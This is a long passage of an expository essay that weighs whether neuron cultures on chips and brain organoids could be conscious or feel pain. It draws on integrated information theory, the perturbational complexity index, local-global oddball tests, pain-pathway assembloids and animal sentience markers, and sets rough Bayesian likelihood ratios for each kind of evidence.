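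In a 2023 open letter, 124 researchers called integrated information theory pseudoscience and warned that public acceptance of it could affect ethical debates, including those about organoid research. A version of their argument appeared in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, along with a reply from the theory's supporters.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues had already made a more precise objection in 2019. A chain of ten layers can replace a network with loops that runs for ten steps, if each layer does the work of one step and passes the result forward. Both networks give the same output for the same input over those ten steps, so if one outputs "I see red", the other does too. But the looped network can have a high Φ, while the chain has none. Since their reports are identical, no experiment that relies on reports could show that only the looped network is conscious. Owen and colleagues summarise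 the conclusion as a dilemma in which the theory is either false or outside science. If the objection works, it also counts against Lamme's theory, which gives loops a similar role.

Supporters can reply that researchers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its reports, and that a theory which explained enough about human brains would deserve some trust when applied to other systems. That is reasonable, but the theory hasn't explained enough yet. Bayne also doubts its starting point, that its five features are self-evidently true of every possible experience. "Pseudoscience" still seems too harsh, because the theory's supporters published risky predictions and saw some of them fail. But those predictions didn't test the claim that matters for cultures, that even the simplest loop has some experience.

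Even a weakly supported theory can affect estimates of whether a culture is conscious. Someone who gives integrated information theory a one-in-ten chance of being true should give nearly any living culture at least about a one-in-ten chance of having some experience, however faint. Similar reasoning may apply to a thermostat, and it doesn't show how likely the culture is to be able to suffer.

| Theory | What it requires | Status in a flat culture | Status in an organoid |
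|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another in both directions, so that every cut loses something | Almost certainly met somewhere in the tissue; amount unknown | Almost certainly met; amount unknown |
| Global workspace | Specialised systems, and a workspace that broadcasts to them | Not met | Not shown; a complex assembloid might meet it |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback that combines features of something perceived | Feedback between neurons, but no sensory areas | Feedback and some brain-like structure, but usually nothing to perceive |
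| Higher-order | Representation of the system's own states | No evidence | No evidence |
| Midbrain (Merker) | One model that combines the body's needs with its surroundings | Not met | Not shown, even with brainstem-like tissue |
| Enactive | Skilled interaction with the world through a body | Absent when idle; very limited in a closed loop | Absent in an incubator; very limited in a closed loop |
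| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Living matter, and probably the regulation of a living body | Alive, but regulates no body | Alive, but regulates no body |

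## Can recordings of electrical activity reveal sentience?

Researchers studying neurons in a dish can't observe most of the mechanisms that theories of consciousness propose, but they can record electrical activity with the chips. If a culture's activity resembled that of a conscious brain and differed from that of an unconscious one, that would be some evidence that the culture has experiences. The more often tissue that feels nothing produces the same activity, the weaker this evidence would be.

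The best-tested signal of this kind is the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), which measures how widespread and varied a brain's response to a single pulse is. PCI is related to integrated information theory but does not measure Φ. In a conscious brain, distant areas should affect one another, so the response should spread. They should also do different things, so the response should vary from place to place.

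### Scoring the response to a pulse

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculated the index in five steps.

1. A magnetic coil held against the head makes a patch of cortex fire. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds.
2. The researchers repeat the pulse 150 times or more and average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the pulse differs each time, so it mostly cancels out.
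3. Software estimates which places in the cortex produced the signal. For each place and moment, it writes 1 if the activity differs significantly from the activity before the pulse, and 0 if it doesn't. This gives a map with one row per place and one column per moment.
4. A compression algorithm counts how many different pieces it takes to build the map.
5. The researchers divide that number by the number expected for a random map with the same share of 1s.

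The compression method, called *Lempel–Ziv*, is a relative of the methods that shrink computer files. It reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as the piece differs from everything earlier in the string. The repetitive string 010101010101 has three pieces:

0 · 1 · 0101010101

After the first two digits, every digit repeats the one two places before it, so the rest of the string is one long copy. The more varied string 010011101000 is just as long but has six pieces:

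0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000

The third piece, for example, is 00 because 0 has already occurred but 00 has not. *Normalisation*, the fifth step, makes maps of different sizes comparable. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives a formula equivalent to

PCI = c ÷ [L × H ÷ log₂ L]

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the map. H is the *source entropy*, which is 1 if half the entries are 1s and approaches 0 as the map becomes nearly blank or nearly full. A map of 60 places and 100 moments has 6,000 entries. If half of them are 1s, a random map would have about 478 pieces, so a map with 120 pieces scores about 0.25. (The formula is meant for long strings and gives misleading values for strings of twelve digits.)

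A response can score low because it stays local or because it is uniform, and one of Casali's volunteers showed both. While the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a chain of responses in different areas at different times, which scored 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief response near the coil, which scored 0.21. A stronger pulse during deep sleep activated much of the cortex, but in a slow, uniform wave that was easy to compress, so it scored only 0.23.

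### How well does it work in people?

Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a *vegetative state* open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, while *minimally conscious* patients show slight or inconsistent signs, such as following an object with their eyes.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
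| Deep sleep or deep anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered the ability to communicate after a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Healthy people's scores when awake do not overlap with their scores when deeply unconscious. The locked-in patients, who could communicate only with their eyes, scored as high as people who could walk and talk. One sleeping volunteer scored 0.46 during a phase of sleep associated with dreaming and reported a dream on waking. The index therefore seems to follow experience more closely than it follows behaviour.

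*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. But the researchers had chosen the cut-off to fit these people, and even a test that makes no errors in 150 people could have a true error rate of about 2%.

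Casarotto's team then applied the cut-off to patients who couldn't communicate. It identified 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%). *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* later reported a detection rate of 92% in another, fairly small group. Nine of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients also scored above the cut-off. They may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong, and nobody could check by asking them.

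PCI is still mainly a research method. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that the need for at least 60 electrodes and complicated statistics may prevent its routine use outside academic centres. It may become more widely used because a faster version needs fewer electrodes and detects 91.9% of minimally conscious patients.

Even a perfect test for consciousness would not be enough to test for sentience, because it would not show whether an experience feels good or bad. A person in agony and a person looking at a grey wall are both awake, and nothing in the results suggests that PCI can distinguish between them.

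### From brains to slices and cultures

The index also works in at least one other species. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that it falls sharply when rats go from wakefulness to general anaesthesia. Researchers have since tried similar measures on tissue outside a body.

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from ferret visual cortex. They recorded from each slice with 16 electrodes and stimulated it with a small current about once every ten seconds. Without stimulation, such slices behave rather like a brain in deep sleep. Bursts of firing lasting about 0.3 seconds alternate with silences of nearly five seconds.

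In this state, a pulse triggered one burst and then a silence. When firing resumed, its timing no longer depended on the pulse. The average score was 0.103. The team then added noradrenaline and carbachol, which imitate chemical signals that help keep a brain awake. The long silences disappeared, a pulse could set off a sequence of responses lasting up to two seconds, and the average score rose to 0.184.

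More firing alone did not have this effect. Another drug, kainate, increased firing more than the first mixture, but the score was only 0.117, not significantly different from that of the untreated slices. In slices from other parts of the cortex, kainate did raise the score, but by less than the mixture. The score depended most on whether each burst could influence later activity or a silence wiped out its effects.

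In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) tried the same thing with the kind of tissue used in most neuron-on-chip systems. They grew nine flat cultures of rat cortical neurons on chips with 60 electrodes. After five to seven weeks, the cultures fired in synchronised bursts that also resembled sleep. The team delivered 120 pulses at each of two sites, added carbachol, waited an hour and repeated the pulses.

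Carbachol broke up the bursts and raised a measure of the complexity of *spontaneous* activity by about 130%. But it barely changed the pattern of the response to a pulse, and PCI rose by only 22%, compared with about 80% in the slices and 100% in people going from deep sleep to wakefulness. Without one unusual culture, the increase in PCI was 11% and no longer statistically significant.

That culture also shows how the normalisation can mislead. Carbachol made its response smaller without visibly increasing its variety. The score still rose, because the smaller response had a lower source entropy and the normalisation divides by that entropy.

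Colombi and colleagues suggest that a complex response requires suitable wiring as well as the right chemicals. A slice keeps the layers and connections that the cortex developed in the animal, while neurons in a flat culture connect more or less at random. The result is mild evidence against consciousness in such cultures, if PCI is a good guide outside the human brain. It also shows why a company shouldn't cite complex spontaneous firing as a sign that a network is awake or conscious, since the cells may just be firing more independently of one another.

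### Why 0.31 means nothing on a chip

The value for one of Colombi's cultures rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after the team added carbachol. In a patient, that would be a change from clearly unconscious to probably conscious. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing such values with human ones, and nobody concluded that the culture had become conscious.

The PCI score depends partly on how it is measured. Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, found that the same ferret slices scored 0.092 with 15 pulses and 0.085 with 60. Electrode size, time-step length and the threshold for recording a 1 can also affect the score. When Colombi and colleagues calculated PCI from slow voltage changes instead of spikes, their untreated cultures averaged 0.207, higher than D'Andola's slices in their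 most awake-like state, even though the slices had far more of the cortex's normal structure.

The scale is different too. Each entry in a person's map summarises the activity of a great many neurons, and the map covers the whole cortex. An electrode on a chip detects cells within a fraction of a millimetre, so variety at one scale needn't imply variety at the other.

Standard equipment would solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't supply a cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues could set theirs at 0.31 because people told them which states were conscious. A culture can't report whether it is conscious, so the validation problem applies here too. The human cut-off also wasn't meant to separate brains from things that have no experience at all.

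Some things that are almost certainly not conscious would pass the test easily. A pseudo-random number generator is a short program that produces an irregular series of digits from a starting number. If a pulse restarted it from the same number each time, it would produce the same series after every pulse. Averaging wouldn't remove the pattern, and compression wouldn't shorten it much, so the score would be close to 1. In a more lifelike example, Barbero-Castillo and colleagues simulated 2,500 neurons on a computer and reproduced the changes in complexity they had observed in slices. Few people would say that the simulation began to feel something when its score rose.

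So a PCI value from a chip is useful mainly for comparisons within the same tissue, or between tissues that a laboratory has tested in exactly the same way.

### Organoid rhythms and premature babies

In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported that human cortical organoids had developed regular waves of electrical activity. This alarmed some people because the team compared the waves with recordings from the scalps of premature babies. According to *‘Consciousnessoids’*, the organoids were about ten months old and received no outside input. The waves depended on glutamate and GABA, the main chemicals that neurons in the cortex use to excite and inhibit one another.

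The team trained a computer model to estimate the age of premature babies from features of their brain activity, recorded when the babies were 24 to 38 weeks old, counting time in the womb. When given the same features from the organoids, the model could predict their age.

Lavazza's *‘Consciousnessoids’* says the software found no significant difference between the patterns of organoids and babies, which is too strong. A program can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand because bones grow on a fairly regular timetable, but matching X-rays don't show that two children are alike in other ways. The organoid result similarly suggests that some features of network activity follow a genetic timetable, even without a body. The model used a list of features, and two recordings can match on all of them but differ in many other ways.

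The result has some bearing on sentience. Lavazza thinks fetuses can probably feel pain after 24 weeks, so tissue that had really developed like the brain of a 30-week fetus would deserve serious attention. But he cautions that similar activity doesn't mean similar experiences. A cortical organoid lacks the brainstem, thalamus and nerves from the skin that a baby has.

Rhythms are common in immature nervous tissue. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of firing sweep across its retina every minute or so, and they continue even in a retina removed and kept in a dish. Hardly anyone thinks an isolated retina feels anything. Researchers could run Trujillo's model on recordings from retinal tissue, spinal cord organoids and flat cultures. If it estimated the ages of these tissues equally well, the match with babies would reflect something about growing neurons in general.

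### Cultures near a tipping point

Suppose each spike in a network causes, on average, σ further spikes in the next time step. If 100 neurons fire at first, about 35 fire ten steps later when σ is 0.9, and about 259 when σ is 1.1. When σ is exactly 1, activity stays steady on average, and bursts of every size occur. Physicists call this a *critical* state. Simulated networks near this state are often good at passing on and storing information. Some researchers also connect it with consciousness, because waking brains often seem closer to it than deeply anaesthetised ones.

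Forough Habibollahi, Brett Kagan and colleagues (2023) looked for critical states in recordings from DishBrain. They reported that the cultures were close to criticality while receiving structured input from the game and further from it at rest. Cultures closer to criticality also tended to play better. But being close to criticality wasn't enough for learning, which also required feedback about the consequences of the culture's actions.

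The team concluded that near-critical activity is a basic feature of processing structured input and doesn't require higher cognition. That seems right, and it makes criticality a poor marker of sentience. Many systems that nobody thinks are sentient can also be critical. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, and close to that temperature it contains magnetised patches of every size. In a well-known computer model, grains dropped one by one onto a sandpile bring it to a state where the next grain may move nothing or start an avalanche of any size.

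Cultures that play Pong get patterned pulses and resting ones don't, so here too the marker could reflect processing rather than experience. Replaying the pulses from another culture's game would help to identify the cause. If the replay brought cultures equally close to criticality, the signal would reflect the input and wouldn't show whether the cultures were engaged in the game.

### Firing sequences without experience

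Tal Sharf's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found more structured activity in organoids. The university's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* describes how the team used chips with thousands of tiny amplifiers to follow single neurons. Within the first few months of growth, the neurons began firing in repeated sequences without any sensory input. For example, when cell A fired, cells B and C tended to follow in a particular order.

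Sharf compares the sequences to an "operating system" and thinks they could be a basis for representing the world. The announcement says that they resemble the brain's "default mode", meaning a background pattern that sights, smells and other input later refine. It also describes an organoid as tissue that can "produce language and conscious thought". No organoid has done either, though the brain that such tissue would normally become can do both.

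The sequences show that tissue with no history of sensory input can produce more than noise or uniform bursts, which weakens one argument against consciousness in organoids. But a sequence is not a representation just because it could later become one. Croxford and Bayne argue that a pattern is a map only if something uses it as one.

The lamprey, whose brainstem steered the first neuron-driven robot, also provides a counterexample. When researchers bathe a lamprey's isolated spinal cord in a suitable chemical, its neurons fire in the same order that makes a whole lamprey swim. These sequences are orderly, built in and useful, yet most people would doubt that a length of spinal cord feels anything.

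The finding also doesn't apply to the cultures in most commercial chips. In a 2025 Nature Neuroscience article, Sharf's group reported similar sequences in slices of newborn mouse cortex, but not in flat cultures of separated cortical neurons. Like Colombi's results, this suggests that cells separated and left to reconnect on a chip lose something that more naturally wired tissue has.

### Would an anaesthetic settle it?

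Anaesthetics seem to offer a way to check whether a signal recorded from neurons in a dish is related to consciousness. If propofol abolishes both consciousness in people and the signal in the dish, the two may be related.

However, anaesthetics act on neurons whether or not they are part of something conscious. Propofol and midazolam strengthen the effect of GABA, which inhibits firing. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues gradually blocked inhibition in their slices and found that complexity fell. In their simulation, it also fell when they made inhibition stronger than normal. So propofol would probably reduce complexity even in a slice that felt nothing. Ether also affects plants. It stops a Venus flytrap from closing when touched, and suppresses the electrical signal that normally makes it close.

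If the signal disappeared under propofol in 95% of sentient cultures and 85% of non-sentient ones, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it disappear in a culture would raise the probability that the culture is sentient from 1% to 1.1%.

A better experiment would use several drugs and predict a different result for each. Simone Sarasso and colleagues (2015) found that PCI falls in volunteers under propofol and xenon but stays high under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people dreaming. Xenon and ketamine are especially useful to compare because both block NMDA receptors, but only xenon lowers the score.

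A team could give organoids propofol, xenon and ketamine at the concentrations that affect people, and also a non-anaesthetic drug that reduces firing by the same amount. If the score fell with propofol and xenon but not with ketamine or the fourth drug, the organoids' response would have changed in the same way as a human brain's. The team would also need to test retina and spinal cord, because if those showed the same pattern, the drugs' effects on neurons would be enough to explain the organoids' result.

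### How far should a recording move anyone?

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the tissue is conscious than if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the tissue is conscious, their prior odds are 1 to 99. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 99, which is a probability of about 4.8%.

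Nobody has measured these ratios for tissue in a dish. The ratios below are rough judgements based on the evidence and counterexamples above, and someone else could reasonably double or halve most of them.

| Recording | Likelihood ratio | A 1% chance of experience becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A culture moves closer to criticality during a game | 1 | 1% |
| One culture has a PCI above 0.31 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
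| A signal disappears under a single anaesthetic | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| An organoid fires in sequences without sensory input | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| An organoid's rhythms match those of premature babies | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| PCI in an organoid follows the human pattern across several drugs, and control tissue doesn't | 5 | 4.8% |
| A pulse produces only brief, local or uniform responses, whatever the drug | 0.5 | 0.5% |
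| No neuron fires at all, and a second method confirms it | 0.05 | 0.05% |

The chance of *sentience* can't be higher than the figures in the last column, and may be lower, because tissue could have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Multiplying the ratios for several signals would wrongly treat the signals as independent, because healthy, well-connected tissue is likely to show rhythms, sequences and complex responses together, whether or not it feels anything.

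The most relevant recordings from flat cultures so far are Colombi's, and they lower the probability that such cultures are sentient. The reduction should be small, perhaps from 1% to 0.8%, because the team tried only one drug and some of the cultures did respond in a more complex way. Recordings from organoids give more reason to raise the probability, mainly because organoid activity seems to develop partly as a brain's does. That increase is still much smaller than the difference between the priors of people who disagree about organoids.

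Complete silence would be much stronger evidence against sentience, because most theories of consciousness require neurons to be active. Supporters of integrated information theory, however, think silent neurons could contribute to experience if they are still able to fire. On their view, silence would be weak evidence if the culture could still fire, but a culture that tetrodotoxin had made unable to fire would very probably feel nothing.

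## Could stimulation tests reveal conscious processing or pain?

Perturbational complexity depends on a network's response to a single pulse. Researchers can learn more from a series of pulses, because the response to the last one may show whether the tissue has picked up a pattern. In the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France proposed testing brain organoids this way. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, quotes Melloni as saying that she doesn't think present organoids are conscious. She finds it conceivable that future ones will be, and wants people to work out now how to test them.

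The framework has eight tests of differing difficulty. 5-tv.ru's *Neuron*, a Russian news report on the article, explains the idea with syllables. Someone who keeps hearing "ba ba ba ba bu" comes to expect the "bu", and notices if the series ends in a fifth "ba". With an organoid, researchers would repeat a series of electrical pulses, change it, and check whether the tissue's activity reflected the change. They would also leave out a pulse that was due. This test is especially useful because a response to a missing pulse can't be a direct effect of the electricity.

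In people, some of the abilities these tests examine accompany consciousness. If an organoid passed several of the tests, Melloni and Dehaene would treat the result as a reason for further study, not as proof that the organoid was conscious.

### An odd sound and a broken pattern

The syllable example comes from the *local-global test*, which Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues published in 2009. Volunteers heard series of five short sounds, each series lasting about two-thirds of a second. The fifth sound either matched the first four or differed from them. In each block of the experiment, one kind of series was common and the other was rare.

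A sound is *locally* odd if it differs from the sounds just before it, and a series is *globally* odd if it differs from the other series in its block.

| Series | In a block where "ba ba ba ba ba" is common | In a block where "ba ba ba ba bu" is common |
|---|---|---|
| ba ba ba ba ba | Nothing odd | Globally odd only |
| ba ba ba ba bu | Locally and globally odd | Locally odd only |

The most important test is a series of five identical "ba" sounds in a block where most series end in "bu". Nothing within the series is unusual, so a brain that responds to it as unusual must have kept track of what usually happens over many seconds. Neural fatigue can't explain the response, because "ba" is the sound the brain has heard most often.

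The brain responds to local oddities within about 200 milliseconds, mainly in and around the hearing areas, even when people are concentrating on something else. The response to global oddities starts after about 300 milliseconds and spreads across much of the cortex. Dehaene interprets this spread as information entering the global workspace. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) notes that the two responses also depend differently on attention and on a person's state of consciousness. So the global response isn't just a stronger version of the local one.

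| State | Local response | Global response |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and listening | Present | Present |
| Awake but absorbed in a visual task | Present | Absent |
| Asleep | Weakened | Absent |
| Sedated with propofol, still responsive | Mostly present | Much reduced |
| Unconscious under propofol | Only in the hearing areas | Absent |
| Vegetative state | Present in many patients | 2 of 22 patients in a 2011 study |

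Kirill Nourski and colleagues obtained the propofol results in 2018 from electrodes inside the heads of six surgical patients. Nourski's team concluded that a global response indicates that a person is awake, but that its absence doesn't show that the person is unconscious. The test detects whether someone has noticed a pattern, and the absorbed volunteers hadn't noticed the one in the sounds, although they were fully conscious.

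Brain injury makes such misses more common. The Paris researchers later tested a larger group of patients, and only about half of those who could communicate showed a global response. The response can still be informative when it appears, since both of the vegetative patients who had it in the 2011 study showed signs of consciousness within days.

The test may also give false positives. In 2015, Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported that 10 of 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest responded to global oddities. Dehaene and others replied that simpler statistical differences between the sounds might explain the finding. If they are right, even specialists can mistake sensitivity to simple statistics for knowledge of a pattern, and researchers testing organoids could do the same.

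### What simple tissue can already do

Neurons on chips can pass the easier tests of this kind. In 2003, Danny Eytan, Naama Brenner and Shimon Marom stimulated flat cultures of rat cortex at two sites, one often and one rarely. The response to the frequent pulses weakened, while the response to the rare pulses grew. The rare response grew only if the frequent pulses were also present, and its growth depended on inhibition by GABA.

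A stronger response to a rare pulse may only mean that the other pathway is tired, which neuroscientists call *adaptation*. *Deviance detection* means that the tissue responds to the break in the pattern itself. To separate them, researchers compare the same electrode under three conditions. In an example with invented numbers, a pulse from electrode A produces 10 spikes when A is the common site. It produces 14 when A is one of ten equally rare sites, so that there is no pattern to break. When A is rare and electrode B is common, it produces 16. The total difference is

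16 − 10 = (14 − 10) + (16 − 14)

so adaptation accounts for 4 of the 6 extra spikes and the broken pattern for 2.

In 2025, Hirokazu Takahashi's group at the University of Tokyo reported that flat cultures of rat cortical neurons both adapted and detected deviance. Their activity also differed between regular and random sequences. The deviance response depended on NMDA receptors, as does the human brain's response to locally odd sounds.

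Human organoids adapt too. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes "repeated-stimulation depression", in which the response weakens as stimulation is repeated. Without the ten-site comparison, researchers testing organoids could mistake this weakening for knowledge of a pattern.

Even a retina removed from the animal can pass the missing-pulse test. In 2007, Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues flashed light at a steady rate onto retinas taken from salamanders and mice. When the flashes stopped, some of the cells fired a burst timed to the flash that would have come next. Slices of rat cortex can also learn intervals. After Hope Johnson and colleagues stimulated slices for two hours with a particular delay between stimuli, the timing of the slices' activity reflected that delay.

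The table arranges such results by difficulty. It draws on these older experiments and is not Melloni and Dehaene's list of eight.

| Ability | Simple system that has it |
|---|---|
| Responding differently to pulses from two sites | Nearly any healthy culture |
| Responding less to a repeated pulse | Flat cultures, organoids |
| Responding to a rare pulse more than adaptation explains | Flat cultures |
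| Responding to a missing pulse in a steady rhythm | An isolated retina |
| Timing activity to a trained delay | Slices of cortex |
| Responding to a globally odd series | No clear demonstration in a dish |
| Recognising the same pattern in new pulses from new sites | No clear demonstration in a dish |

Flat cultures would probably pass several of the easier tests, but almost nobody would consider them conscious as a result. The last two abilities are more interesting, but a few lines of code could reproduce them by tallying the last twenty series and flagging any that differed from the most common kind. The global test is useful in people because a human brain seems to need conscious attention to pass it. Nobody knows whether an organoid would pass it the way a human brain does or the way the code does.

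The headline of Starr (2026), *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, overstated the results of a recent experiment with connected organoids by claiming that the tissue had "learned something". According to Sözcü's *Kavanozdaki 3 beyin birbiriyle konuşmaya başladı*, Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo built networks of one, two or three human organoids and delivered 100 pulses a day at each of two sites for two weeks. Software then tried to identify which site had received the pulse from activity elsewhere in the network. Its accuracy began close to the 50% expected from guessing, because the team had chosen sites that produced similar responses. Accuracy improved clearly only for the three-organoid networks.

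That is a lasting change, and it suggests that connecting organoids adds something. But the three-organoid networks also had their two sites in separate organoids, and the software did the identifying. The result belongs near the top of the table, among the easiest abilities.

Memory would also be a poor criterion for consciousness. People with severe amnesia are plainly conscious though they form almost no lasting memories, while a slice of cortex can retain a delay it was trained on. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that a panel unanimously agreed that organoids aren't conscious, based on definitions that involve forming and retaining memories. The panel may well be right, but those definitions are weak support for its conclusion.

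### A pain pathway in a dish

None of the sequence tests measures whether an experience feels bad. The closest work seems to be from Sergiu Pasca's laboratory at Stanford, which in 2025 joined four human organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The first organoid contained sensory neurons like those with endings in the skin. The other three resembled the part of the spinal cord that receives those neurons' signals, the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex), and the cortex.

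The team applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. It activates a receptor on sensory neurons that also responds to heat. A dye that glows when neurons are active showed a coordinated response across the assembloid. The team also altered a sodium channel called NaV1.7. People born without this channel can't feel pain, and some variants cause extreme pain. Removing the channel disrupted the synchrony between the four parts, while a variant linked to extreme pain made them more synchronised than normal.

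This makes the assembloid a promising model for testing painkillers, but its response to capsaicin is very weak evidence that it feels anything. Even human kidney cells respond to capsaicin if they have the receptor for it. David Julius's group identified that receptor in 1997 by putting genes from sensory neurons into kidney cells and using a similar dye to see which cells responded.

*Nociception* is the detection of damage or of stimuli that might cause it, and pain is an unpleasant experience. Either can occur without the other. When a surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient, sensory neurons still fire and signals reach the spinal cord, but the patient feels nothing. Someone with a phantom limb can feel pain in a foot that no longer exists. Even an experience of pain needn't always be bad. People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that can follow damage to the brain's insula, say that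 a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind it, and some even smile.

Pasca's group built the pathway that helps a person locate a stimulus and judge its strength. Other pathways, through the brainstem and regions such as the amygdala and insula, contribute more to how unpleasant the stimulus feels. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* quotes Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, as saying there is no suffering if the pathway for this "emotional aversion" doesn't exist.

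Charo is probably right about this assembloid, but her reasoning assumes that scientists know which circuits produce the unpleasantness, and they disagree about that. ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026) describes Marshall Devor and Mark Baron's hypothesis that the feeling of pain arises in the brainstem. They point out that extensive damage to the cortex usually leaves pain intact, whereas damage to particular parts of the brainstem causes coma. If they are right, the cortical organoid in Pasca's chain is less important than it seems, and adding a working brainstem would be the more significant step. Kathuria's assembloid already has a brainstem component.

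A lack of pain wouldn't rule out other kinds of suffering. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu note that the brain has no pain receptors, but suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation. That is possible, but people find isolation distressing partly because they are used to company and sensation, and an organoid in an incubator has never had either.

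### Markers borrowed from animals

Two behavioural criteria for animal sentience are tolerating harm for a reward and seeking painkillers. Hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks inside their shells abandon poor shells more readily than good ones. Lame chickens eat more feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do. Engineers could build closed-loop versions of these tests, along with a test of learned avoidance, but simple systems are known to do most of what such tests would measure.

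| Marker | Closed-loop version | Similar result in a simple system |
|---|---|---|
| Learned avoidance | Certain firing patterns bring strong pulses | Headless cockroaches and severed spinal cords learn it |
| Trading harm against reward | One action brings both strong pulses and glucose, in varying amounts | Bacteria weigh an attractive chemical against a repellent one |
| Seeking painkillers | One firing pattern releases a painkiller | Single neurons fire more when their firing brings dopamine |

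Learned avoidance is the easiest test to adapt to neurons on chips, but it is the weakest evidence of conscious processing or pain. In 1962, Adrian Horridge hung headless cockroaches above a salt solution so that one insect received a shock whenever its leg touched the liquid. A second insect received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of its own leg's position. The first learned to keep its leg up, and it did better than the second when both were then able to control their shocks. Later experimenters got similar results from a single isolated ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, with its leg attached.

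James Grau and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1998 on rats whose spinal cords they had cut. When a rat's hind leg received a shock each time it straightened, the part of the cord below the cut learned to keep the leg bent. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not learn this, and they later had trouble learning it even when keeping the leg bent would have prevented the shocks.

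Both experiments used the control that DishBrain lacked, so learning is the best explanation of their results. But a person with a completely severed spinal cord can't feel a burn on the foot. If a severed cord can learn avoidance without anyone feeling anything, learned avoidance in a culture barely raises the probability that the culture feels anything.

One could reply that the spinal cord itself feels something, as the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued in 1853. He based this partly on the fact that a decapitated frog will wipe acid off its side, and may use its other foot if it has lost the one it would normally use. The philosopher Hermann Lotze answered that the cord might be carrying out habits formed while the frog still had a brain. Pflüger's view isn't absurd, but it raises concerns far beyond a few dishes of neurons, including whether the severed cord feels something in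 every patient whose spinal cord has been cut.

Trade-offs look more sophisticated. In an animal, pain and food arrive through different senses, so the animal needs a place where it can compare them. In a culture, two electrodes close to the same neuron are enough. The neuron might fire whenever

(weight of the reward signal × its strength) − (weight of the harm signal × its strength)

exceeds some threshold. It would then accept stronger pulses for more glucose without any need for the pulses to hurt.

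The painkiller test has the best design, because animals that aren't injured show no special interest in the drug. The test would make little sense for a flat cortical culture, which has no nociceptors and therefore nothing obvious for a painkiller to relieve. Pasca's assembloid does have these sensory neurons. An experimenter could add capsaicin on some days only, and check whether the tissue released a painkiller more often on those days. Local anaesthetics such as lidocaine would be a bad choice because they stop neurons from firing. If an activity pattern happened to release lidocaine, it might persist simply because the drug prevented any further activity.

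Responses to rewards are just as easy to misread. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* proposes rewarding organoids with glucose, or with transmitters "that generate pleasurable sensations (for example, dopamine)". In the early 1990s, Larry Stein and colleagues squirted dopamine onto single neurons in slices of rat hippocampus whenever the neurons fired in bursts. The bursts became more frequent, but not when the same doses were given at unrelated times. Few people think a single neuron enjoys dopamine. Dopamine may not produce pleasure in whole animals either, since rats that have lost nearly all of it still lick their lips at the taste of sugar.

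### Do cultures "prefer" predictable pulses?

Descriptions of game-playing cultures often suggest likes and dislikes. Geekweek's *Mózg na czipie zastąpi dzisiejsze komputery?*, a Polish article on organoid computers, describes rest as a reward for reaching a goal and "unpleasant" doses of stimulation as a penalty for mistakes. Such language makes it natural to say that DishBrain's cultures preferred regular bursts to the random pulses that followed a miss.

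Woodlice show why this can mislead. They move a lot in dry air and slow down in damp air, so they gather in damp places even if no woodlouse compares the two. A culture could end up avoiding random pulses for the same reason, if those pulses disrupted its connections and regular bursts left them mostly unchanged.

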